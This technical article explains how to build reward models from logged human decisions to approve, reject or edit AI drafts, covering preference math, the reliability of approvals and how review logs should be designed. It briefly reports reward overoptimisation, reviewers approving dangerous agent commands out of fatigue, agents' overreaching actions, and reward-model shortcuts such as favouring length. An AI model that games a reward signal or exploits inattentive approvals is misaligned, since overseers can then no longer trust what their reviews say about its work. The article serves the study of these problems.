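# Training a reward model from logged human decisions to approve, reject or edit AI outputs

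## Reward models and the records of human review

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs, where a higher score predicts that people will like the output better. Developers build reward models because nobody can read everything an AI system writes. People judge a sample, and the reward model predicts how they would judge the rest. For most of the method's history, the judgements came from paid annotators, who compared outputs two at a time. Many organisations now have a second source. When their staff check AI-written text before it goes out, the software often keeps a review log, which records each output and whether the reviewer approved, rejected or edited it. Converting this log into training labels takes several steps, and nearly all of them require guessing what the reviewer was thinking.

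### What a reward model is for

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. The model processes the prompt (the request that the output answers) together with the output, so the number scores the output as an answer to that prompt.

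Reward models are mainly used to train the model that writes the outputs, called the policy. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model has only learned to judge text like its training data. Optimising the policy too strongly for the score leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

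An application can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates several outputs for one prompt, say eight, and the application keeps the one with the highest score. Generating each answer then takes eight times as much compute.

### The Bradley–Terry model

People who compare two outputs supply choices, and a reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number at all, and call r the score. A line of algebra then gives

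P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference in scores. If output A scores 2.5 and output B scores 1.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same idea to predict who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

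Training runs the formula backwards. The developer has a set of preference pairs, each of them two outputs for the same prompt with a label for which is better, and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

When the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The gradient on each score has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the option the annotator didn't choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore mostly adjusts the scores of pairs that the model orders incorrectly.

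This model of how people judge outputs could be false. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would make it true. Each output has a fixed true value, each annotator sees that value with a private bias added, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two outputs follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-like curve. The paper also notes that a method made for tournaments is an odd fit for this data. In a public arena where people vote between chatbots, 130 models played more than 26,000 matches each on average, while an output in a reward model's training set is typically compared only once. No method could estimate a separate rating for every output from so few comparisons. Reward modelling works, where it does, because a single network scores all the outputs and can apply what it learns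 from one to similar ones.

Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley–Terry form is unnecessary. A reward model that ranks outputs correctly can be used for optimisation even if its probabilities are inaccurate, and an ordinary classifier, which takes outputs one at a time, can also learn such a ranking.

### Only differences within a prompt count

Adding 100 to both scores in the worked case gives A 102.5 and B 101.5, but the difference is still 1 and the predicted chance is still 73%. The same holds if the added amount varies from prompt to prompt, as long as all the outputs for one prompt get the same amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives this as a formal proposition and concludes that the loss carries information about which of two responses should score higher, but not about whether either is good. Two unusable answers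 can form a valid preference pair if one is slightly better than the other.

The early papers set the zero point of the rewards by convention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and rescaled them to average zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its rewards so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Neither choice affects which output wins a best-of-n selection. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a constant to the rewards for each prompt also doesn't change which policy is optimal in the standard training set-up with its penalty for drift.

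Problems arise when someone compares scores across prompts, which the owner of a review log is quite likely to want to do. They might let every output above a cut-off skip review, or send the day's lowest-scoring outputs to a senior colleague. On the algebra alone, a ranking across prompts could be worthless.

In practice, reward model scores seem to be useful for comparing responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to 378 prompts, each with four human-rated responses, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This changes how responses to different prompts rank against each other, but not their order within a prompt. The subtraction made the selected set worse for all six of the main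 reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six were trained on pairs, and the two largest drops were among those three. The raw scores therefore held useful information about which prompts had better answers, even though the pairwise loss does not require this.

That finding concerns rankings within one pool of responses and doesn't justify using a fixed cut-off. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of responses on half of their data, then applied it to a related dataset. There it kept between 46% and 60% of responses for five of the six models.

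### Training on pairs without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score with the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen reference copy, multiplied by a constant. The derivation also produces a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels because the loss uses only differences between outputs for the same prompt.

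A policy can thus also serve as a reward model, since its log-ratio can be used as a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an implicit reward model, and the kind with an extra scoring layer an explicit one. The two can rank responses differently even when they start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs through the same loss. In experiments with six language models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit kind was usually less accurate on paraphrases and translations of the test data, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

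Razin and colleagues' explanation, supported by theory and experiments, is that implicit reward models depend more on the exact wording of a response. Raising the score of one response may not raise the score of another that makes the same point in different words, and may even lower it. Their tests also suggest that a rival explanation is wrong, at least as a general account. It holds that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. But on a puzzle about finding a closed route through a network that visits every point once, the implicit models distinguished right answers from wrong ones over 99% of the time without being able to produce a single right answer. For an organisation whose AI system and house style will both change, explicit reward models are probably the safer default.

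### Comparisons for pay and decisions at work

Developers at first bought preference pairs. Christiano and colleagues had contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the pair stayed out of the data. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and a task took several hundred to several thousand answers, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

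Collecting human judgments of text took more labor. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts from labelers recruited through a freelancing site and two labeling companies. The training set took thousands of hours of the labelers' time. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labelers' choices against their own. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained using these comparisons to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such references.

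Paid annotators compare two outputs for the same prompt, and their only job is to say which is better. A specialist checking an AI-written report is also trying to get the report out. Developers find records of such reviews attractive in large part because the specialist makes these decisions as part of their own work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who edit an AI's text need the result for themselves, so one can assume their edits are of reasonable quality, whereas annotators need payment and usually a quality check. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that asking users for ratings interrupts them and is hard to do at scale, while ordinary use leaves traces without anyone having to ask.

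For any busy office, I think the argument from stakes is weaker than it looks. Having a stake in today's report does not give a reviewer a stake in the training data, and a reviewer can stop editing as soon as the text is good enough. Misra and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an edit may only partly improve a response. The argument from cost is more convincing, because the log already exists, grows every working day, and contains the prompts that the system actually has to answer.

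The review log lacks pairs of AI outputs for the same prompt. In an invented example, four specialists review 1,000 drafts, where a draft is the AI output as the reviewer first sees it. Each draft answers a different prompt, and one specialist reviews each. They approve 700, edit 220 and reject 80. For every edited draft, the log also stores the final text, which is the version after the reviewer's changes.

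Each of the 700 approvals and 80 rejections is a judgement of one output by itself, and nobody in this office ever compared two drafts. Misra and colleagues treat an untouched draft as an "empty edit", whose final text is identical to the draft. This is sensible bookkeeping for some purposes, but an empty edit is useless as a preference pair. Identical texts get identical scores whatever the reward model has learned, so the loss stays at 0.69 and provides no gradient.

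Pairing each approved draft with each rejected one would instead yield 56,000 pairs from 780 decisions, but the two drafts in each pair would answer different prompts. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason against comparing responses across prompts. They argue that such comparisons can make annotators' labels more reliable, because the responses tend to differ more in quality. Their argument concerns annotators who compare the two responses directly. In the log, one specialist approved a draft on Monday and another rejected a different draft on Thursday, perhaps by a different standard, and each decision can be interpreted in more than one way.

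Only the 220 edits provide two texts for the same prompt and some reason to think the second is better. These pairs still differ from the ones annotators used to get. Misra and colleagues note that in the standard method, both outputs are independent samples from the policy. In the log, the policy wrote only the draft, and a person edited it into the final text.

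## What approving, rejecting and editing each reveal

A specialist reviewing a draft can send it unchanged, spend time improving it, or throw it away. If we assume the specialist compares these three options and picks the best one, we can work out what the decision reveals. Real reviewers are often less careful, but the assumption shows how much a decision could reveal even in good conditions.

### Keep it, fix it or throw it away

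Suppose the reviewer compares all three options on one scale of value. Let D be the value of the draft, F the value of the final text the reviewer could turn it into, and X the value of discarding it. Editing also takes effort, which reduces the value of that option by c. Approving then gives D, editing gives F − c, and rejecting gives X.

Suppose a reviewer values a draft at 6, the text they could edit it into at 8, and discarding it at 4. On a busy afternoon, the effort of editing subtracts 3, leaving 5, so the reviewer approves the draft. On a quiet morning, the effort subtracts only 1, leaving 7, so the reviewer edits it. The log will contain different decisions for the same draft even though the reviewer's taste hasn't changed.

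In general, the three decisions imply the following:

- approve: D ≥ X and F − D ≤ c
- edit: F − D > c and F − X > c
- reject: X > D and F − X < c

An approval shows that the draft was at least as good as nothing and that any improvement the reviewer had in mind wasn't worth the effort, so the draft may still have had faults. An edit shows that the reviewer thought the final text was enough of an improvement on the draft to justify the effort, but it doesn't show whether the draft was usable. If the draft in the example had been worth 2 instead of 6, the reviewer on the quiet morning would still have edited it, because editing (7) would have been better than rejecting (4) or approving (2).

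We can't distinguish effort from possible improvement using decisions alone, because both affect the decision only through F − c. A reviewer who sees how to raise the draft from 6 to 8 with an effort of 3 makes the same decision as one who sees no possible improvement and would need an effort of 1 to edit. Both approve, because editing would give 5 and approving gives 6.

The value of discarding a draft, X, can also change. Suppose the software gains a button that produces a fresh draft in ten seconds, which raises X from 4 to 6.5. The busy reviewer now rejects the draft worth 6. In the log, these new rejections look like a sudden fall in draft quality.

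This matters for training because reviewers' effort often varies with the content of the draft. If an overworked specialist handles all the tax reports and an unhurried colleague handles all the pension reports, a reward model trained to predict approvals will learn to score tax reports higher. Length could have a similar effect. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which studies how to allocate limited human checking, assumes, rather than measures, that the effort of checking a response depends on its length, ranging from a quarter of the standard amount to four times as much. If the assumption is roughly right, reviewers will leave faults in long drafts that they would have fixed in short ones, and a reward model trained on their approvals may favour length.

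Misra and colleagues measure a draft's deficiency by the edit distance, meaning how much text the user changed. This can greatly understate the changes the user wanted. In the worked example, the busy reviewer's approval would count as zero deficiency because they changed nothing, even though they could see an improvement worth 2.

### Choices as evidence about what people value

The three-option model is a case of reward-rational choice, a framework that Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) for robots that learn from people. They treat a person's behaviour as an approximately optimal choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. To interpret a behaviour, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done, and then what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour, which Jeon and colleagues call the option's grounding.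 For example, switching a robot off is a choice between letting it finish its planned movement and having it stay where it is.

People don't always pick the best option, so the framework makes better options more probable without making them certain:

P(option) = e^(β × value of option) / sum of e^(β × value) over all the options

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. With the three options above and β = 1, the busy reviewer approves 67% of the time, edits 24% and rejects 9%. The unhurried reviewer edits 71% of the time and approves 26%.

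Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from the idea that people settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. If we know only how far a person falls short of the best option on average, the formula gives the distribution over their choices that assumes nothing else. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

Jeon and colleagues catalogue types of feedback, including close relatives of all three decisions. When a person improves a robot's movement, they interpret this as a comparison between the original and the improved version, which matches an edit. Switching a robot off resembles a rejection. The paper also covers reward and punishment, drawing on experiments in which people judged a robot relative to what they expected of it, so that a punishment means the behaviour was worse than expected. If reviewers do the same, their standards will rise as the policy improves,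 and they may reject a draft in December that they would have approved in January.

A reviewer's choice of whether to approve, reject or edit is also informative. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice. For example, switching a robot off reveals different things depending on whether the person could have corrected it instead. They tested the idea with simulated people guiding a robot through a grid with patches of lava. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so the best move was to switch the robot off. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than a learner that ignored them, and it chose better routes in new layouts.

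The method fails when people don't weigh their options. When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate formed badly distorted beliefs and chose worse routes. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the assumption for people who choose poorly between types of feedback. For a review log, the assumption means interpreting every approval as a decision that editing wasn't worth the effort. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much thought reviewers give to their approvals.

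### Approvals: excellent, good enough or unread

The choice model covers excellent drafts, which the reviewer can't improve, and good enough drafts, which the reviewer could improve but not easily. It doesn't cover unread drafts, because the reviewer never learned their value.

A reviewer can sensibly approve drafts without reading them. Suppose reading a draft has a utility of −0.5, sending out a bad draft has a utility of 0, and discarding a bad draft has a utility of 4. Reading gains 4 each time it catches a bad draft, so it is worthwhile only if more than one draft in eight is bad. Once the policy improves beyond that point, a reasonable reviewer stops reading, and the logged approvals no longer carry information about individual drafts.

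The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without looking, although it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show whether people are looking, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine.

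Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of the permission prompts, so they are evidently able to say no. Plans get more attention than commands, but rejecting a plan also disrupts little because the agent hasn't started the work, and a plan usually contains more to disagree with.

An experiment on the same page is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so they may have been more careless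 than they would be with their own files. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to want a low figure.

Independent results are less extreme. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. They stopped about 60%, more than four times the share Anthropic's testers did. The participants were there to supervise an agent through a simulated day, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do and met a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Most office reviewers are probably more like the testers, since they have a report to get out and expect the draft to be fine.

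The catch rate determines how informative an approval is. Suppose one draft in ten is bad and reviewers approve 97% of the good ones. If they catch 13.6% of the bad ones, an approval only lowers the chance that a draft is bad from 10% to 9.0%. If they catch 60%, an approval lowers it to 4.4%. A rejection is much more informative, even at the 13.6% catch rate, where it raises the chance that a draft is bad from 10% to about a third.

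For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. How closely people checked an action depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what the action could lead to. Salerno and colleagues advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. That advice concerns software that remembers a user's permissions, but it applies equally to training data.

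Reading a draft also influences the reader's opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right. With wrong suggestions, the inexperienced ones got 20% right and the very experienced ones 46%. Most of the radiologists agreed with a wrong suggestion even though they had looked at the images. A careful reviewer can therefore approve a wrong output, and the chance of that depends partly on the reviewer's experience.

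Approval rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors and nurses in live trials made little use of software-drafted replies to patients, and that almost all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, recorded 115 hours of screen activity from 50 professionals in 40 occupations as they worked with AI agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. Two annotators labelled what the professionals did with 692 of the agents' outputs. The professionals adopted 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. The annotators counted an output as adopted if they could see it go into the work unchanged, so the label records what the person did and does not directly measure the output's quality.

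An approval rate from one of these settings should not be applied to another. People checking commands approved 97% of them, while clinicians answering patients had an approval rate near zero, but this difference is little evidence of which system writes better text. The clinicians were sending the replies to their own patients, and changing a sentence or two takes little effort.

### Rejections: bad, unneeded, duplicate or badly timed

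Software projects provide the best evidence on rejections, because much of their review happens in public. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to the code in a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it or close it. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) began with 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests that AI agents had submitted to well-known projects. They inspected 353 of the rejected ones by hand, with two annotators judging each case. In 35.7% of them, the agent had clearly failed, for example because the code didn't pass its tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, because the change was a duplicate, had been superseded by another, had gone stale, or had been submitted only as a test. For the remaining 33.1%, the annotators found no reliable sign of a reason.

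A developer who labelled all 353 as bad outputs would have clear support for only about a third of the labels. The labelling errors would also be uneven across agents. In the full set, maintainers rejected 46% of the pull requests from an agent named Devin and 29% of those from OpenAI's Codex, but the annotators found clear failures in 24% of Devin's rejections and 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these rates puts clear failures at about 11% of all pull requests for Devin and 14% for Codex, which makes Codex's rate the higher one. Failures among the unexplained rejections could reverse that order.

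Other researchers' counts support the general pattern, though their categories differ. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests from AI agents and found that the most common problem was that no person had meaningfully engaged with them. In 24 cases, maintainers had said they didn't want the feature. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that an automatic rule had closed 17.3% of rejected bug fixes for inactivity, while maintainers had closed 5.9% in favour of another fix and 1.0% as low priority. Some pull requests failed because the AI model's provider had cut off the agent for making too many requests.

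*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample had no clear feedback explaining the rejection. That is about twice the share Peralta and colleagues found, perhaps because they had already excluded pull requests without any human comment.

An office probably has fewer stale and duplicate drafts than an open-source project, where anyone can submit work that nobody asked for. They still occur, for example when a client cancels, two people request the same report, or the figures arrive after the meeting. In the choice model, these events lower D because the text no longer has a use, but they don't change the text's quality. The reward model's input doesn't include these events, so training will attribute their effects to the wording.

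People may also reject an output because of cost. One of the professionals in Hayati and colleagues' recordings used an AI tool to generate a video clip of a schoolyard in Zanzibar. The professional judged the sound unusable and gave up on the clip because there were no credits left for another attempt. If more credits had been available, the log might have shown a modification instead.

A rejection can also be narrow or broad. Someone who rejects a report may dislike this particular analysis of the sales figures, or may think that nobody should analyse those figures at all, and the next draft should be very different in each case. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

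### Edits: nearly right or barely salvageable

An edit seems the most informative of the three decisions because it shows what the reviewer wanted instead, but it is harder to tell from an edit how bad the draft was. One architect in Hayati and colleagues' study received a floor plan from Claude and spent about fourteen minutes redrawing it in design software, keeping the zoning but reworking the lobby and the storage area. Another reviewer might only have fixed a typo in a plan, and both changes would count as modifications.

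Professional habits also affect the label. Legal professionals modified 41% of outputs and adopted 57%, which leaves about 2% for rejections. Professionals in other fields modified no more than 22%. Hayati and colleagues connect this with lawyers' reluctance to use AI text unchanged. The figures also suggest that lawyers repair outputs that people in other fields would reject, so the AI drafts that lawyers edit could be worse on average than those edited in other fields. The sample is too small to be sure.

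The size of an edit is a poor guide to how serious the fault was. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording how people and AI agents work together, gives an invented example from a law firm. An AI assistant helps a junior lawyer review a contract, and the junior approves a clause that limits liability to 12 months of fees. A partner changes the limit to 24 months and adds one exception, because this client always gets those terms. The edit changes only a few words but reverses the decision. In another of the paper's examples, a reviewer rewrites a paragraph of a reply to a customer in a warmer tone, which changes more text but not the decision.

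CHAP records this difference in a field named intent_preserved. The reviewer sets it to true if the edit expresses the same decision better, and to false if it replaces the decision. Shahid and colleagues argue that the two kinds of edit call for different fixes. Frequent rewording suggests that the agent makes the right decisions but presents them badly, while frequent replacement suggests that its judgement is wrong. The field could be just as useful for training a reward model, since a developer may want to give a replaced decision more weight than a rewording.

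Some edits reveal almost nothing about the draft, because they add facts the AI model was never given (ungrounded edits) or follow one reviewer's habits.

An approval can also hide an edit. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 28 were merged after the agent revised its work in response to a reviewer, and another 28 after the reviewer changed the code directly. All 56 are labeled "merged", as are the 288 that had no visible feedback. If a log stored only the last version and its status, the policy would get credit for the reviewer's corrections.

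### What a usable log has to store

Most of these ambiguities shrink or disappear if the log records more than the decision. The table shows a made-up entry for one report in the office with four specialists.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact draft | The 900 words the reviewer first saw | Which text the judgement applies to |
| Context shown | The client's request and one of two source files; buttons to approve, edit or reject | What the reviewer could check, and what else they could have done |
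| Policy version | Model name, release and instructions | Whether two drafts came from the same system |
| Reviewer | Specialist 3, six years in the job | Whose standards the decision reflects |
| Time taken | 40 seconds, 52nd item of the day | Whether anyone read the draft, and how much effort an edit took |
| Final text | Same as the draft | What the reviewer changed |
| Reason | None given | Whether a rejection concerns quality, need or timing |
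| Later fate | Client sent it back after three days over a wrong tax rate | Whether the decision held up |

If the log held only the first and sixth fields, this approval would become a positive label. All eight fields make it fairly clear that the label is worthless. The reviewer spent 40 seconds, late in a long day, on 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at the usual speed of about 240 words a minute.

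Short review times are more informative than long ones, because a reviewer who leaves a draft open for an hour may have been doing something else. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes looking at several signs together to judge whether human approval of an AI agent's actions is real: the distribution of approval times, the rates of editing and rejecting, and whether the screen showed the approver what the action would affect. It also describes a more direct test, in which the organisation occasionally inserts a proposal with a known error, counts how many reviewers catch it, and intercepts it before it does harm. An office could plant a few such drafts a month to estimate its own catch rate instead of relying on Anthropic's.

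It is easy to overlook what the reviewer was shown when they made the decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the user had approved a command from a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. Similarly, an office reviewer might approve a table of figures without access to the spreadsheet behind it. Their approval may be a fair judgement of the prose, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are correct. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. A log needs to mark these approvals as automatic, because no person made a decision.

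What happens after a rejection also helps explain it. If a specialist rejects a draft and then writes the report from scratch, the draft was probably bad. If nobody ever writes the report, the office probably didn't need it. But much of this happens outside the review software. The architect in Hayati and colleagues' study carried out a plan from Claude in a separate design program, where the agent could not observe it. When Hayati and colleagues asked AI models to work out from a recording whether a professional had adopted, modified or rejected an output, GPT-6 Astra with video did best, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across models, rejections were harder to recognise from the chat transcript alone. The labels can be partly recovered afterwards, but storing the outcome when it happens is much more reliable.

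CHAP's short sample record of an override, its term for a reviewer's edit, concerns a reply to a customer about a damaged order. The record includes the reviewer, the time, a hash (a short code computed from the text) that identifies the agent's draft, each change, and the final reply. The reviewer explains that the tone was "too procedural for an eight-year customer with repeated failures", and adds two tags, one for a warmer tone and one for a suggested goodwill credit. The record also cites the company rules on refunds and credits. For rejections, CHAP provides a reason category, such as "false-positive" when a programmer dismisses a mistaken warning from a code-checking agent.

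Anyone who wants to train on these records needs to keep the draft itself. A hash can confirm that a text is the original, but nobody can reconstruct the text from it. The sample lists the new wording without the old, although Shahid and colleagues say that an override should preserve a snapshot of the original. The sample also has no field for what the reviewer saw or how long they spent, though the time between the review request and the decision gives an upper limit on the time spent.

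Tags are most useful when a team agrees on a short list in advance, because a developer can then sort thousands of entries without interpreting free text. For rejections, the list should at least separate faulty drafts from those that were unneeded, duplicates or too late. Shahid and colleagues caution that an override can be wrong even with a reason attached, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or in a hurry. They also warn that the protocol can't detect a person who approves without reading.

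They also warn that recording reasons must not overburden reviewers or encourage mechanical approval. In the choice model, for example, a reviewer rejects a draft worth 3.5 if discarding it is worth 4 and editing it is worth 3 after subtracting the effort. If every rejection also requires a form, and filling it in subtracts 1, rejecting is worth only 3, so the reviewer approves a draft that they think is worse than nothing. Picking a reason from a list with one click takes much less effort than a form, and also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals would reduce the extra effort of rejecting compared with approving.

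## Turning an edit into a preference pair

An edited draft leaves two texts in the review log for the same prompt. To turn them into a preference pair, a developer keeps the prompt, labels the final text as the better answer and labels the draft as the worse one. The reward model then trains on the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(final text) − r(draft))

In the office with four specialists, this gives 220 pairs.

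*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel et al., 2024) explains why preference labels taken from edits might be more reliable than an annotator's. An annotator has to form a preference between two finished texts, whereas a translator correcting a machine translation already has a preference and writes the second text because of it. The paper therefore calls these preferences reliable "by construction". This matters in translation because earlier research found that people were less consistent when choosing between two translations than when rating translations on a five-point scale.

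People who try to improve a text don't always succeed. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then showed both versions to a different labeler who didn't know which one was edited. The second labeler preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time. If a second reader preferred the office's edits at the same rate, they would agree with about 188 of the 220 labels and disagree with 32.

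The second labelers preferred 88.6% of the edits that made a summary longer, but 76.2% of those that made it shorter. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the edits added length. If the office's edits are similar, a reward model could order most of the pairs correctly just by scoring the longer text higher.

In all 220 pairs, a person has edited the better text but not the worse one. This gives a reward model another shortcut: it can reduce its loss by learning to recognise traces of human editing, such as the office's own abbreviations. This doesn't help it choose between two new drafts, since no person has edited either of them.

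### Weighting, splitting and dropping edits

The basic construction treats a corrected comma and a rewritten report alike. One way to distinguish them is to require a larger gap in scores when the preference is stronger:

loss = −log σ(r(final text) − r(draft) − m)

If the final text scores one point higher than the draft, the loss is 0.31 with m = 0 and 1.31 with m = 2, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions two methods that estimate the strength of each preference from reward scores and adjust training to it. A review log has no reward scores, but it has the edit distance, which a developer could use to set m or simply multiply the loss.

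Weighting preference pairs by edit distance can penalise a system most for drafts where it sensibly declined to guess. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who used AI-written answers to complete a form with technical and commercial questions. The median answer kept only 1.2% of the AI's text. The pricing answers, where the system had left a placeholder for a person to fill in instead of inventing a price, kept none.

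Standard wording also distorts the measurement. The completed form shared 26% of its ten-word sequences with the blank form because both contained the same questions and instructions. Unless a developer removes such text first, the measurement will overstate how much of a draft remains after editing.

A different approach is to split the edit into parts. In an example from *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), a user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" in a medical note to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". An alignment algorithm marks "patient" and "aspirin" as kept; "takes", "one" and "daily" as removed; and "doesn't want to take" as added. Training then makes the kept and added words more probable and the removed words less probable, with a separate weight for each group.

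Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards, on edits in which doctors and scribes had changed only about 6% of the words. They measured how closely the model's notes matched the edited ones, using a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.394, plain imitation of the edited notes 0.381, and DPO at most 0.379. They suggest that DPO did worse because it penalises the whole draft, even though most of the draft's words also appear in the edited note.

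An explicit reward model gives one score to a whole text, so this method doesn't work for it directly. A developer could instead apply each of the reviewer's changes to the draft separately. If the reviewer corrected a figure and softened the opening, this would give one pair that differs only in the figure and another that differs only in the opening. But the reviewer never judged these intermediate texts, and some of them could be worse than the draft. For example, correcting a figure in a table but not in the sentence that discusses it creates a contradiction.

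Many developers will also want to drop trivial edits, but they can't identify these by length alone. When a labeler replaced "loved" with "liked" in one of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, their reward model raised the summary's score by 0.82. The model wrongly lowered another summary's score by 0.64 after a small improvement.

It is better to sort edits by what they change. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to make English-to-Hindi machine translations more conversational and standardise their punctuation, so they used a language model to select about 24,000 human corrections that did either. An office that cares only about content could instead drop edits that change only spacing or punctuation, and keep every change to a number, a name or a "not". If it dropped 30 of its 220 edits, it would have 190 pairs left.

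### The balance equation

The Bradley–Terry model may not fit these pairs even if the final text is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry form from an assumption they propose about how users edit.

For a given prompt, let π(A) be the probability that the policy writes text A. Let q(B|A) be the probability that a user who receives A edits it into B, and let c(A) be the expected edit distance when a user receives A. Misra and colleagues define an ideal policy, π\*, which stays close to the original policy but favours texts that need less editing:

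π\*(A) = π(A) × e^(−c(A)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls how much the edit distance matters, with a smaller β making it matter more. The balance equation is then

q(B|A) / q(A|B) = π\*(B) / π\*(A)

If the ideal policy produces B twice as often as A, users who receive A are twice as likely to edit it into B as users who receive B are to edit it into A.

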